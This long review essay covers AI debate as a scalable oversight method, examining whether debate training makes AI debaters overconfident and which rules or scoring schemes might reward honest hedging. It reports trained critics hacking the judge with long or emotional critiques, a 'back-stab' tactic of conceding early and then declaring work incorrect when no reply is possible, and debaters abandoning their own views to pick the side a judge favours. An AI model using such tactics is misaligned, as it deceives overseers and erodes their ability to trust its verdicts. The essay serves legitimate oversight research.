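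The post argues that the critic's style mostly doesn't matter, because developers would keep only the generator's first answer at deployment. This is a reasonable defence if the generator stays well behaved, but the same model learns both roles, and the experiments did not test whether the critic's style carries over to other tasks. The generator also had to give a final answer or be penalised, so it couldn't earn a reward by saying it didn't know.

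### Winning by length

These results depended on word limits. In preliminary runs without them, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The DeepMind researchers then limited critiques and replies to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, and reduced the reward in proportion to the number of words over the limit. The limits did not apply to the generator's solution or to either player's private reasoning. Debate worked about equally well at all three limits, though critics used more emphatic language at 150 words.

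The researchers now think that judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also acknowledge that these restrictions may leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error clearly or with enough nuance.

For hedged reasoning, the task may matter more than the limits. The critic had instructions to find one decisive error and ignore minor issues, which is good advice in mathematics, where one error can ruin an answer. It would be poor advice for a question that depends on several weak reasons, because refuting one should change little.

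### Critics that object to everything

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with open models and easier mathematics problems. The model's solutions became more accurate during training. With a weak judge, training with debate worked better than training the solver against the judge alone, but worse than training it on true answers.

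Unlike in the DeepMind experiments, the judge got much worse. In debates with four turns, it increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotional language. In what Wells and colleagues call a back-stab strategy, the critic sometimes began by saying that the solution "appears correct", then declared it "INCORRECT" in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Counting concessions may be an unreliable way to measure honesty, since these critics learned to concede for tactical reasons.

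The solver could keep improving because even a badly biased judge can give a useful training signal. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. This judge makes many mistakes, but a correct solution is still three times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. But the judge's acceptance rates would be a poor guide to how likely a particular solution is to be correct.

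Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic gains nothing from honesty and speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic when the solver exposes a spurious objection, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. With a stronger judge, the same trend took longer to appear. The published training curves come from a single random seed, so the exact pattern may not repeat.

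The DeepMind paper attributes the different results to Wells and colleagues' easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training, and to their tight limit on the model's reasoning. Critique length may also matter, since Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) per turn, while DeepMind limited its critics to 150 words.

### Picking the best of many arguments

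Developers can also study this pressure without training a model, by selecting persuasive arguments as Khan and colleagues did. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) did this for programming problems, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This let them simulate stronger or weaker selection for each role.

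On the programming problems, choosing solutions that the judge liked without hearing a critic lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this. But choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. The tests covered only 28 main questions, so small benefits could have gone unnoticed.

Developers could leave the critic untrained so that it is less likely to learn bluster, but in preliminary tests the DeepMind researchers found that critics not trained alongside the generator gave no improvement over the baseline. Training can teach a model new tricks, whereas selection only chooses among arguments it already produces, so a generator in training may eventually learn to beat a critic that never changes.

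Arcadia Alignment told its critics "Do not hedge" and forbade them to concede, so its experiment can't show whether selection favours confident critics over hedging ones. The critics also had no private space to think, so they sometimes raised an objection, realised it was wrong and moved on to another. The researchers report that this made the judge very suspicious, even when the critic eventually found a real flaw. Yet admitting a mistake while reasoning aloud may be a reason to trust someone more.

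One example shows the kind of certainty that selection can reward. A program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. A critic checked this case and conceded that 6 was correct, but still argued that the formula must fail elsewhere. After reading this, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critic said the true value was 4 and that this "definitively breaks the formula", which lowered the judge's estimate to zero.

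Both critics had miscalculated. The walker takes one step to reach the first tip, one to return and an average of three more to reach the other tip, so the true value is 5. A judge that checked the number would have caught both mistakes. The judge was right to reject the formula, but the winning critique relied on a false calculation that it presented as conclusive.

### Do debaters become surer of themselves?

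Debaters' private confidence can also rise without any training. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, asked AI debaters to privately estimate their chances of winning. The average rose from 72.9% to about 83% during the debates. Since only one side can win, the two sides' estimates should average 50%, so the debaters started out overconfident and became more so after hearing their opponents.

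These estimates concern winning, not the truth of the debaters' claims. A debater might give its answer a 30% chance of being true and an 80% chance of persuading the judge, and both estimates could be well calibrated. The models also weren't trained to debate, so the rise can't show what training does. It suggests that facing an opponent isn't enough to make a debater less confident of winning, and a debater that expects to win may have little reason to concede.

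None of these studies measured how often debaters hedged, or how well their confidence matched the truth, before and after training. Arnesen and colleagues checked calibration only for the judge. The DeepMind researchers described changes in style and estimated how often the generator impersonated the judge, but did not count hedges or ask the players for probabilities. Wells and colleagues wanted to measure honesty but postponed it because it is harder to define.

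Some of this could be done with existing data. Wells and colleagues published debates on 20 questions from six stages of training, so researchers could rate how certain the critic sounds at each stage when the solution is correct and when it is incorrect. If the critic came to sound equally certain in both cases, the judge could not use its certainty to tell them apart. Twenty questions would give only a rough answer, and measuring calibration properly would also require asking the critic, at each stage, for the probability that the solution is wrong.

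## Rules that let a debater choose a side, agree or concede

Debaters who train to win stop conceding because concessions lower their reward. A third view is that this results from the rules of particular experiments, and that debate itself neither rewards nor punishes hedging. In most of these experiments, researchers assign each debater an answer and the judge has to pick one. If debaters could defend what they believe and say so when they agree, and if the judge could reject both cases, no debater would have to claim 95% confidence in an answer they think is 30% likely.

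In the earlier example of two exaggerating debaters, letting both choose a side would improve the verdict but leave the judge badly overconfident. The evidence makes answer A 70% likely, so both would choose A, and the judge would pick the better-supported answer. But if each debater earns more when the judge is surer of the answer it defends, both still gain by claiming 95%, and neither has a reason to argue for 70%. A judge who averages their claims then ends up at 95% and scores −1.35 on average under Michael and colleagues' rule, compared with −1 when the debaters had to take opposite sides and their exaggerations cancelled out.

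### When the arguer picks the answer

Kenton and colleagues compared two formats that give the arguer some choice. In open consultancy, the consultant answers the question and then defends its answer. In open debate, one debater does the same, but its opponent must defend the other answer. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did the arguing, and it chose the correct answer on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.

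In open consultancy, judges sided with the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Compared with that, judges in open debate sided with the free debater a little less often when it was right and much less often when it was wrong. Open debate did not always make judges more accurate overall, because the model was usually right. On questions about the hidden texts, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with either format, and weaker judges did worse with debate.

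Two judges can be equally accurate overall but give a model different incentives in training. Suppose a model chooses the right answer 84% of the time. In consultancy, the judge accepts 85% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. In debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. Both judges are correct about 74% of the time, but only the debate judge rewards right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Training with the consultancy judge gives the model no incentive to drop a mistaken belief and a strong incentive to defend it better.

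Letting a consultant choose its answer can also make mistakes harder to catch. Judges were less accurate when the consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when the researchers had assigned it one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the consultant chooses wrongly on harder questions, whereas random assignment also makes it argue for wrong answers to easy ones.

These results provide little evidence about hedging, because the researchers reused debates with assigned sides, selecting those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The arguers' instructions called for a "scholarly yet assertive tone", and consultants also had to consider how important it was not to concede. The experiment therefore tested which answer a model defends, but didn't let the model choose how firmly to defend it. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters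 choose their answers, even if they choose the same one.

### Choosing the side the judge prefers

A debater that can choose its side may not choose the one it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with 145 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked four AI models each question several times and in different words, and kept only questions on which every model's view was stable. When a model could choose its side in a debate or consultancy, they first told it about a judge who was likely to disagree with it.

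When the models had a description of the judge, they often abandoned their own view and chose the side they expected the judge to favour. They rarely did so without one. A debater's choice of side can therefore reflect what it thinks will win, which is a problem for a rule meant to make debaters sincere. Developers could hide information about the judge, but a model could still learn the judge's preferences over thousands of training debates.

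The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but their arguments against those beliefs got higher ratings from a second AI model, which compared individual arguments without knowing who had written them. Carro and colleagues suggest that insincere arguments may be more elaborate, as human lies sometimes are, though they doubt that the comparison with people necessarily holds.

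The debate judge did not play the character in the description, and its own opinions may have influenced its decisions. It chose the same side of a given question in 78% of consultancies and about 85% of debates, whoever was arguing. If the judge shared the models' moral views, that could explain why sincere arguments won more often, even if they were no better.

### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* goes further by letting the second debater, the critic, choose whether to agree or disagree with a solution written by the first, the proposer. Both then defend their positions over two rounds, and the judge can find both of them right or both wrong. The paper compares this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

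The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out a rule from examples. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Macro-F1 is the average of 2C / (2C + E) and 2W / (2W + E), where C is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, W is the number of wrong ones it rejects, and E is its total number of wrong verdicts. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all is right 75% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

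The table compares consultancy with debate for five pairs of models. One point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict, according to an AI reviewer that read a sample of the transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Verdicts that wrongly approved a solution | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|
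| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 points | 28% → 18% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 points | 18% → 8% | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B (code) | +14.0 points | 16% → 9% | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B (code) | +1.4 points | 14% → 14% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 points | 13% → 15% | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs, mainly because their judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The changes for the other two were not statistically significant.

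In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage over the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Because the two conditions were either both present or both absent in all five pairs, the results don't show which mattered more.

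In one programming example, a program printed 4 when its input was zero, but the right answer was 1. The critic identified this input but misreported what the program would print. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved it with 99% confidence. Letting the critic disagree sincerely did not help, because the judge never worked through the program with that input.

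Debate's advantage over consultancy also shrank when the judge was stronger. Replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model raised macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but left it at about 0.84 in debate, which cut debate's advantage from 14 points to 3.3. With simpler instructions as well, the advantage fell to 1.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Debate seems to help here by supplying a judgement the judge could not have made alone.

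A critic's agreement is useful evidence that a solution is correct, but it is far from proof. In the larger Qwen pair, about 74% of all solutions were correct, compared with 91% of those the critic endorsed. But across the five pairs, critics endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong solutions, usually after adopting the proposer's way of looking at the problem. These critics were free to agree, and they were more likely to miss errors than to invent them. They also had to either agree or disagree, so a critic that was 60% sure of an error could not show that uncertainty in its choice.

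#### Why one critique was nearly enough

Judges did about as well when they read only the solution and the critic's opening message as when they read the full exchange. In the three pairs that benefited, the two sets of verdicts matched 94% to 99% of the time. The opening message already contained the critic's overall judgement and usually something to check, such as an input on which the program might fail. Once a judge had checked that, further argument rarely changed its verdict.

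Adding another speaker was not enough to improve results. When the judge heard from two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, the larger Qwen pair did not clearly improve and the smaller one got worse. Later speeches could also change verdicts without significantly improving macro-F1, as in the smaller Qwen pair, where the full exchange turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections.

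This is a good reason to use a single critique when an overseer wants one verdict from trained models, but a weaker reason to leave out replies during training, where a critic could learn that nobody will answer the objections it makes up. Even without such training, critics objected to correct programs in 3% to 11% of all programming cases. One critic skipped a line while tracing a program, then repeated the mistake after the proposer had pointed it out.

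#### When both debaters were wrong

In an earlier experiment with similar rules, Elasky and Nakasako, who also led the later study, let debaters choose their positions and let the judge find both right or both wrong. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in one. In one set of programming debates between two proposers, the judge was right 11% of the time when both solutions were wrong, compared with 62% in consultancy. The researchers suggested that a judge who sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that at least one of them must be right.

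They later blamed the programming result largely on the benchmark. A review found problems in 57% of its original tasks. In one task, the instructions implied a list of ten dates, but the test accepted only a list of nine. Two debaters followed the instructions and failed the test, so the judge who approved their work was counted as mistaken.

Faulty tests probably don't explain all of debate's failures. Debate did significantly worse in six of the eight comparisons with two proposers, and only four of the eight involved programming, so at least two of the failures were on visual puzzles. The models were also weaker than most of those in the later study, but it still seems unsafe to assume that a judge allowed to reject both sides will do so when it should.

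### Letting debaters defend "uncertain"

Letting debaters choose their position would encourage hedging more if the options included "uncertain" or a range such as 60% to 80%. Some questions need such an option. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer to a question about a common misconception. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the debater defending the wrong answer interpreted it to suit its case. For those six questions, "It depends what the question means" would have been a better answer than either option.

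A debater could abuse this rule by choosing "uncertain" whenever it expects to lose. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns 0 and "uncertain" always earns 0.6. The debater should then commit to an answer only if it has more than a 60% chance of winning. If the judge nearly always recognises the truth, this is close to what we want, because the debater commits when its answer is more than 60% likely to be right. But if the judge is easy to persuade, a debater should still commit to an answer it thinks is only 30% likely to be true if it has an 80% chance of winning. Another debater might choose "uncertain" despite being 90% sure of its answer, because the answer is hard to explain.

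The judge could instead accept "uncertain" only when the debater justifies it. The debater would then have an incentive to make easy questions look hard, perhaps with long arguments that nobody can fully check.

Ranges have a similar problem. A debater who puts the chance of a bridge opening by June between 10% and 90% will rarely be wrong, but has said almost nothing. An opponent could offer 55% to 65%, but a judge can't tell from one bridge whether the narrower range is better calibrated. A rule that rewarded narrow ranges without checking them against outcomes would encourage overconfidence again.

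Neither Kenton and colleagues nor *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested such an option. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that preliminary training runs that allowed draws did no better than training against the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. But a draw differs from a justified "uncertain", since two debaters can draw while both sound sure.

### Rewarding concessions

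A developer could also reward a critic for conceding. Suppose attacks succeed against 20% of correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones, and each success earns a reward of 1. A reward of 0.3 for agreeing would then lead a well-informed critic to accept correct solutions and attack wrong ones. If the critic learned to bluster well enough to defeat 40% of correct solutions, it would go back to attacking everything. If the developer then raised the reward for agreeing to 0.8, the critic would agree with everything.

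Such rewards also mean that one side's gain is no longer the other's loss. If the author of a solution gets 1 when it is approved and the critic gets 0.3 for agreeing, their combined reward is 1.3 when the critic agrees but only 1 when the critic attacks. A model that plays both roles could learn to approve its own mistakes if it came to pursue the combined reward.

Rewarding smaller concessions would encourage token ones. A debater arguing for fuel in the ship example could earn the reward by admitting that the captain's handwriting is hard to read, without mentioning the locked radio room. The critics in Wells and colleagues' work learned to concede early and attack in their final turn, so the reward should at least depend on the debater's final position.

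*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses another approach in its instructions for programming debates. The critic loses if it disagrees with a solution that the judge approves, and both sides can win if the critic agrees with a correct one. The critic no longer benefits automatically from attacking, but it has an incentive to predict the judge's decision. In the larger Qwen pair, the consultancy judge approved about 86% of solutions, though only about 74% were correct. With such a judge, a critic could do well by agreeing almost every time.

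The critics in that study read about these payoffs but did not train on them. In a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers accepted that their format is not adversarial and said they wanted to test versions under optimisation pressure. This matters because such pressure stopped DeepMind's critics from conceding.

The same DeepMind team tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether by supporting a solution or attacking it. This removes the motive to attack correct work, but the critic improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too hard to persuade. Developers could also use this method only on questions with known answers, and would have to hope that the trained critics argued for the correct verdict on other questions too.

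### Making each side name its weakest point

A rule requiring every debater to state the weakest point in its case would stop honest debaters from losing just because they admitted a weakness. But debaters could easily follow the rule insincerely. A debater could choose an objection it has already prepared to answer, which persuasion research suggests would make its case more convincing, or name a real but minor flaw to distract the judge from a serious one.

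The opponent could enforce this by pointing out a worse weakness, and the debater would be penalized for leaving it out. But then the opponent would gain by claiming to have found one in every debate, and the judge would have to decide which weakness matters more. If a case rests on five equally weak reasons, the judge may have no good way to decide. Each reason is only a minor weakness, and the main limitation is that all five together support only 71% confidence.

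The DeepMind team tried a related instruction about weaknesses in the other side's work. In one version of the critic's instructions, they told a critic who couldn't find an error to point the judge to the part of the solution that most needed checking. Training overrode this, as it did the "honest broker" instructions. An instruction to name one's own weakest point might fail in the same way if the reward still depended only on winning.

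*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends a version that is easier to check, in which critics name the premise that would change the verdict if it were false. The study did not test this advice. In the ship example, the debater for fuel might say that its answer depends on the gauge having worked. The opponent could then look for a passage about a broken gauge, or show that the answer fails even if the gauge worked. That would make a misleading choice of premise easier to expose, but the debater could still exaggerate how strongly a working gauge supports its answer.

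## Rules that reward stated probabilities

A debater can exaggerate how strongly a fact supports its answer because its reward doesn't depend on any probability it states. Developers could change that by asking debaters for probabilities and rewarding them under a proper scoring rule, as Michael and colleagues did with their judges. This works well if somebody eventually learns the true answer; otherwise, developers need a more elaborate protocol.

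### Why honesty earns the best score

Suppose a debater thinks an answer has probability p of being right and reports q. Under the Brier score, its penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. On average, it can expect a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The reported probability affects only the term (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p. Overstating or understating it increases the expected penalty. The table shows the result for a debater who puts the probability at 70%.

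| Reported probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.2725 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

The logarithmic rule also favours honesty but penalises extreme errors more. A debater who reports complete certainty and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score.

These are averages, and exaggeration still scores better on most single questions, as it did with Price and Stone's two financial advisers. Developers therefore have to add up scores over many questions instead of awarding a win on each. After 54 questions like this one, there is about a 98% chance that a debater reporting 70% will have a lower total penalty than one reporting 95%. Slight exaggeration takes many more questions to detect, because reporting 75% instead of 70% adds only 0.0025 to the expected penalty per question.

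### When the judge's verdict replaces the truth

Overseers most want debate for questions whose answers nobody can look up, so developers can't score a debater's stated probability against the correct answer. They could score it against the judge's verdict instead, but the debater would then do best by reporting how likely the judge is to accept its answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. If it believes its answer is 70% likely to be right but expects the judge to accept it 90% of the time, an honest report of 70% has an expected squared-error penalty of 0.13, while a report of 90% has a lower one of 0.09.

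The debater also writes the argument that the judge reads. Even with a perfect forecast, its expected penalty is p(1 − p), where p is now the chance that the judge accepts its answer. That penalty is 0.21 at 70% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the debater gains by making the judge more predictable, for example by persuading the judge more thoroughly.

Checking some answers against the truth helps, but only if developers don't mix those scores with scores based on the verdict. If they score a random 20% of questions against the truth and the rest by the verdict, the debater's best report is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 90%, or 86%. If they score only the 20%, the best report is 70% again, but the debater gets feedback on only a fifth of its answers. The debater must also be unable to tell which questions developers will check, which is hard to arrange if the questions with known answers are mostly the easy ones.

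### Training on known answers

Some researchers avoid the problem by training only on questions with known answers. The usual method of training models to reason rewards only correct answers, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) modified this method by having the model state its confidence after each answer and subtracting the Brier penalty from its reward.

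An honest model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect a reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model has no reason to give a worse answer just because it can be more certain whether that answer is right. A logarithmic penalty would not guarantee this. With natural logarithms, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model would do better to give an answer it knew was wrong and report 0% confidence, which earns zero.

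Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training on correctness harmed calibration, while their version improved it without making answers less accurate. Calibration also improved on kinds of questions the model had not trained on.

An answer can sound confident even when the probability stated beside it is low. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores the reader's forecasts. The model writes a passage that may include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A reader, played by another AI model during training, uses the passage to forecast the answers to related questions, and the writer gets a higher reward when those forecasts are good. The reward is lower if the passage makes the reader too sure, whether through a number or a confident tone.

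After this training, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters was better calibrated than comparison models trained to be factual, and about as accurate. Tests with both human and AI readers supported this, and the gains extended to scientific and medical questions.

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simpler signal, which was whether a simulated listener accepted or rejected the model's answer. Training favours answers that are right and accepted, or wrong and rejected, so the model learns to sound sure when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. When people took the listener's place, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones as before. The trained models hedged more and sometimes declined to answer, but they also used an authoritative tone and added detail when they were right. A good debate rule would produce similar behaviour, since a speaker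 who hedged everything equally would not help the listener tell right answers from wrong ones.

None of these models had an opponent. If developers then trained such a model to win debates, the new reward would work against what it had learned, and none of the three studies tested which would have the stronger effect. Developers could instead reward a debater for the accuracy of the judge's final forecast, which would apply Band and colleagues' reward to debate. DeepMind's researchers tried something close to this with their critic, which improved only slowly.

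### Challenging one probability at a time

Debate protocols built on probabilities are meant to work without known true answers. A human judges small steps, and an opponent picks which step needs judging.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, extended the idea of cross-examination, in which debaters question copies of each other that don't know how the debate continued. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and has a plan for reviewing the studies. The debate goes as follows:

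1. Debater A carries out the plan. Wherever a step needs human judgement, A states the probability that a human rater would say yes, given the steps before it. For one study, A says there is a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in its methods.
2. A random number settles the step, so the study counts as flawed with probability 75%. Each debater gets half of the random number from a copy of the other, which stops either of them from choosing the outcome.
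3. Debater B can let A continue or stop the debate and dispute the 75%.
4. If B disputes it, human raters examine that one study. A wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%, and B wins otherwise.
5. If B never objects, A's final result stands.

A would lose a challenge by saying either 95% or 50% here. Exaggeration is risky even though nobody knows for certain whether the study is flawed. However, A is predicting what raters would say, so if most raters would dismiss a sound study because of its dull title, the winning probability includes that mistake.

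The proof needs far more raters than anyone could hire. Its tolerance for error in A's stated probability depends on a number K, which limits how much errors in individual judgements can change the final result. If K is 1, an error of one percentage point in every judgement changes the result by at most one point. Even then, A's stated probability can be off by only about a sixth of a percentage point, and the verifier collects about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof work. About 40 raters would usually be enough to tell 75% from 95%, but a looser tolerance leaves more room for exaggeration, and small exaggerations can add up in a long argument.

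Holland and colleagues showed that a debater in this protocol can win despite a slight bias in its reports. They propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over a recent run of reports. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so the tolerance can shrink by a factor of the square root of the number of reports. If a single report may be off by five points, an average over 100 reports might be allowed to be off by half a point. A steady bias of two points would then pass every individual check but fail the check on the average.

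Holland and colleagues prove that, under this rule, an honest debater with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater with a large enough steady bias wins less than 1% of the time. The check takes a lot of human work because the verifier has to gather human judgements on every report in the run. They designed it to stop debaters from passing on hidden information, but it could also catch steady overclaiming. An overseer would have to count each error as positive when it favours the debater, because a debater can exaggerate by giving a number that is too high for one claim and too low for another.

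### Splitting a claim and estimating the parts

Cross-examination requires debater A to write out the whole argument. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows only one branch of the argument. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities.

Alice might say that caffeine does help, because at least two of three trials are sound and show a benefit. Imagine that all three really are and do, so the honest probability is 100%, but Bob wants her to lose:

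1. Alice answers yes, and Bob gives that answer a probability of 60%.
2. Alice says that Bob's estimate is too low and presents the three trials as subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each trial. If he now admits that all three are certainly good, his numbers contradict his 60%, and Alice collects a reward proportional to the 40-point gap.
4. Alice picks the trial on which she thinks Bob is most wrong and says whether his number is too high or too low. In a longer debate, she would now split that subclaim too.
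5. At the end, the judge checks one small claim directly, and Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error on it.

To avoid the contradiction in step 3, Bob has to lower his probabilities for the trials. The smallest reduction that works is to 73% for each, and he must also claim that trials fail in pairs. Alice then picks any trial, the judge finds that it is good, and Bob's estimate is off by 27 percentage points.

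The stakes rise from round to round so that Bob can't come out ahead by lying early and telling the truth later. For this split they could be 4/9 for the opening answer, 2/3 for the consistency check and 1 for the final check. Alice's expected rewards are then:

| Bob's estimates | Opening | Consistency | Final check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, then 100% for each trial | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
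| 60%, then 100% for each trial | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 60%, then 73% for each trial | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so his best choice is to be honest from the start.

The protocol is most useful when Alice lies. She might defend a false conclusion with 100 steps that must all hold, where one step is wrong and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the conclusion is false and that each step is 99% likely to be right. Alice has to pick a step and will almost certainly pick a true one. Bob's estimate for that step is off by only one percentage point, so she earns almost no reward. This is an obfuscated argument, but Bob can win by stating calibrated doubt, without finding the bad step. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare him to a reviewer of software written as one giant function, who can be fairly sure it has bugs without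 knowing where they are.

#### The price of stability

Bob could use the same trick against an honest Alice. If all 100 of her steps are true, he can still call the conclusion false and give each step 99%, so she can't expose an error larger than one point. The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest prover only if her argument is stable. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities change the main claim's probability by at most ρε, however the errors are related. When Alice needs two of three subclaims to be true, ρ is 1.5, which is why Bob's 40-point lie required errors of 27 points. When she needs all three, ρ is 3, and when she needs all 100 steps, it is 100.

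An unstable argument loses whether or not it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as limiting usefulness but not safety, since a false argument can't win on average either. The first version of their paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

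The theorem falls short of a working method in several ways. The proof builds Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists but leaves training to find it. Bob's work may also grow slightly faster than 4^q, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. 4^q is 64 for three subclaims and over a million for ten. The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. Alice must also commit to her strategy before Bob responds, which in practice means updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

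Readers of *Prover-Estimator Debate* raised other limits in the comments. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two similar systems, and that a much stronger Alice could defeat Bob. Another reader asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as rating every cheerful claim as probable. Alice could exploit such a bias because she writes the subclaims, and Irving agreed that this was a big issue. A judge biased toward confident wording at the final check would create the same problem.

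Beth Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments, because in her view the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had described. She thought it plausible, though, that the honest debaters in those experiments could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Only experiments on how people and models argue can show whether that is true.

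#### A successor without probabilities

The 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues covers the same class of problems but no longer requires anyone to state a probability. Alice says which subclaims are true, and Bob gives each subclaim a weight. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as he can while ensuring that any set of errors large enough to overturn her conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. If Alice says all three trials are good and her conclusion needs only two, each trial gets a weight of one half, and the sum is 1.5. If her conclusion needs all three, each gets a weight of 1, and the sum is 3.

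These sums are the same numbers as the stability values above. Bob can also use them to work out how likely he is to catch a lie. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs only two good trials out of three. If it is false, at least two of the trials must be bad, so a trial picked at random is bad at least two thirds of the time. If the sum is above an agreed limit, Alice loses for making a fragile argument.

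The guarantee is stronger than in prover-estimator debate, because it holds for each question separately and doesn't require developers to train Bob against a particular Alice. A debater with many reasons for its conclusion expresses caution here by showing how many of them could fail before the conclusion does, rather than by stating a probability such as 70%. A judge can check that number from the structure of the argument, without knowing whether the debater's probabilities are usually right.

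#### Reasons that fail together

Alice needs redundant evidence to make an argument stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if each human judgement in an argument has enough independent supporting evidence, she can always build a stable version by taking a majority vote over that evidence. They warn that questioning the judges can't establish whether the evidence is independent.

An unreviewed post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, calculates what happens when the evidence isn't independent. Suppose each of three trials has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, at least two trials are misleading 2.8% of the time. If all three used the same badly designed exam and fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. If errors always come in pairs, so that exactly two trials mislead whenever any does, the figure is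 15%. Increasing the number of trials to 11 reduces the chance of a wrong majority to about 0.03% if they are independent, but leaves it at 10% if they all share the same exam.

Weak correlation also limits the value of extra evidence. If the errors in n pieces of evidence have a pairwise correlation of c, the evidence is worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent pieces. With a correlation of 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces, and with 0.1 the limit is 10.

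A judge who examines the trials one at a time will not notice the correlation, because each trial has the same 10% error rate as before. The post suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates and not trusting a majority vote when the correlation is too high, though a patient debater could behave well until it had a good record. The same problem affects anyone who argues from many considerations, since ten reasons taken from one press release can look like a careful, many-sided case.

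### Market making

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes another approach, which uses two models. The first predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of the procedure. The second writes whatever would move the human furthest from that prediction. These steps repeat, and training should lead the first model to a prediction that no further argument would change. The prediction works like a market price, and the second model like a trader who profits from finding a mistake in it.

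The trader has no assigned side, so it can exploit both overconfidence and excessive caution. If the first model says 95% and the human would settle on 70% after hearing the counterarguments, the trader earns a reward by supplying them. If the first model says 50% instead, the trader argues for a higher probability.

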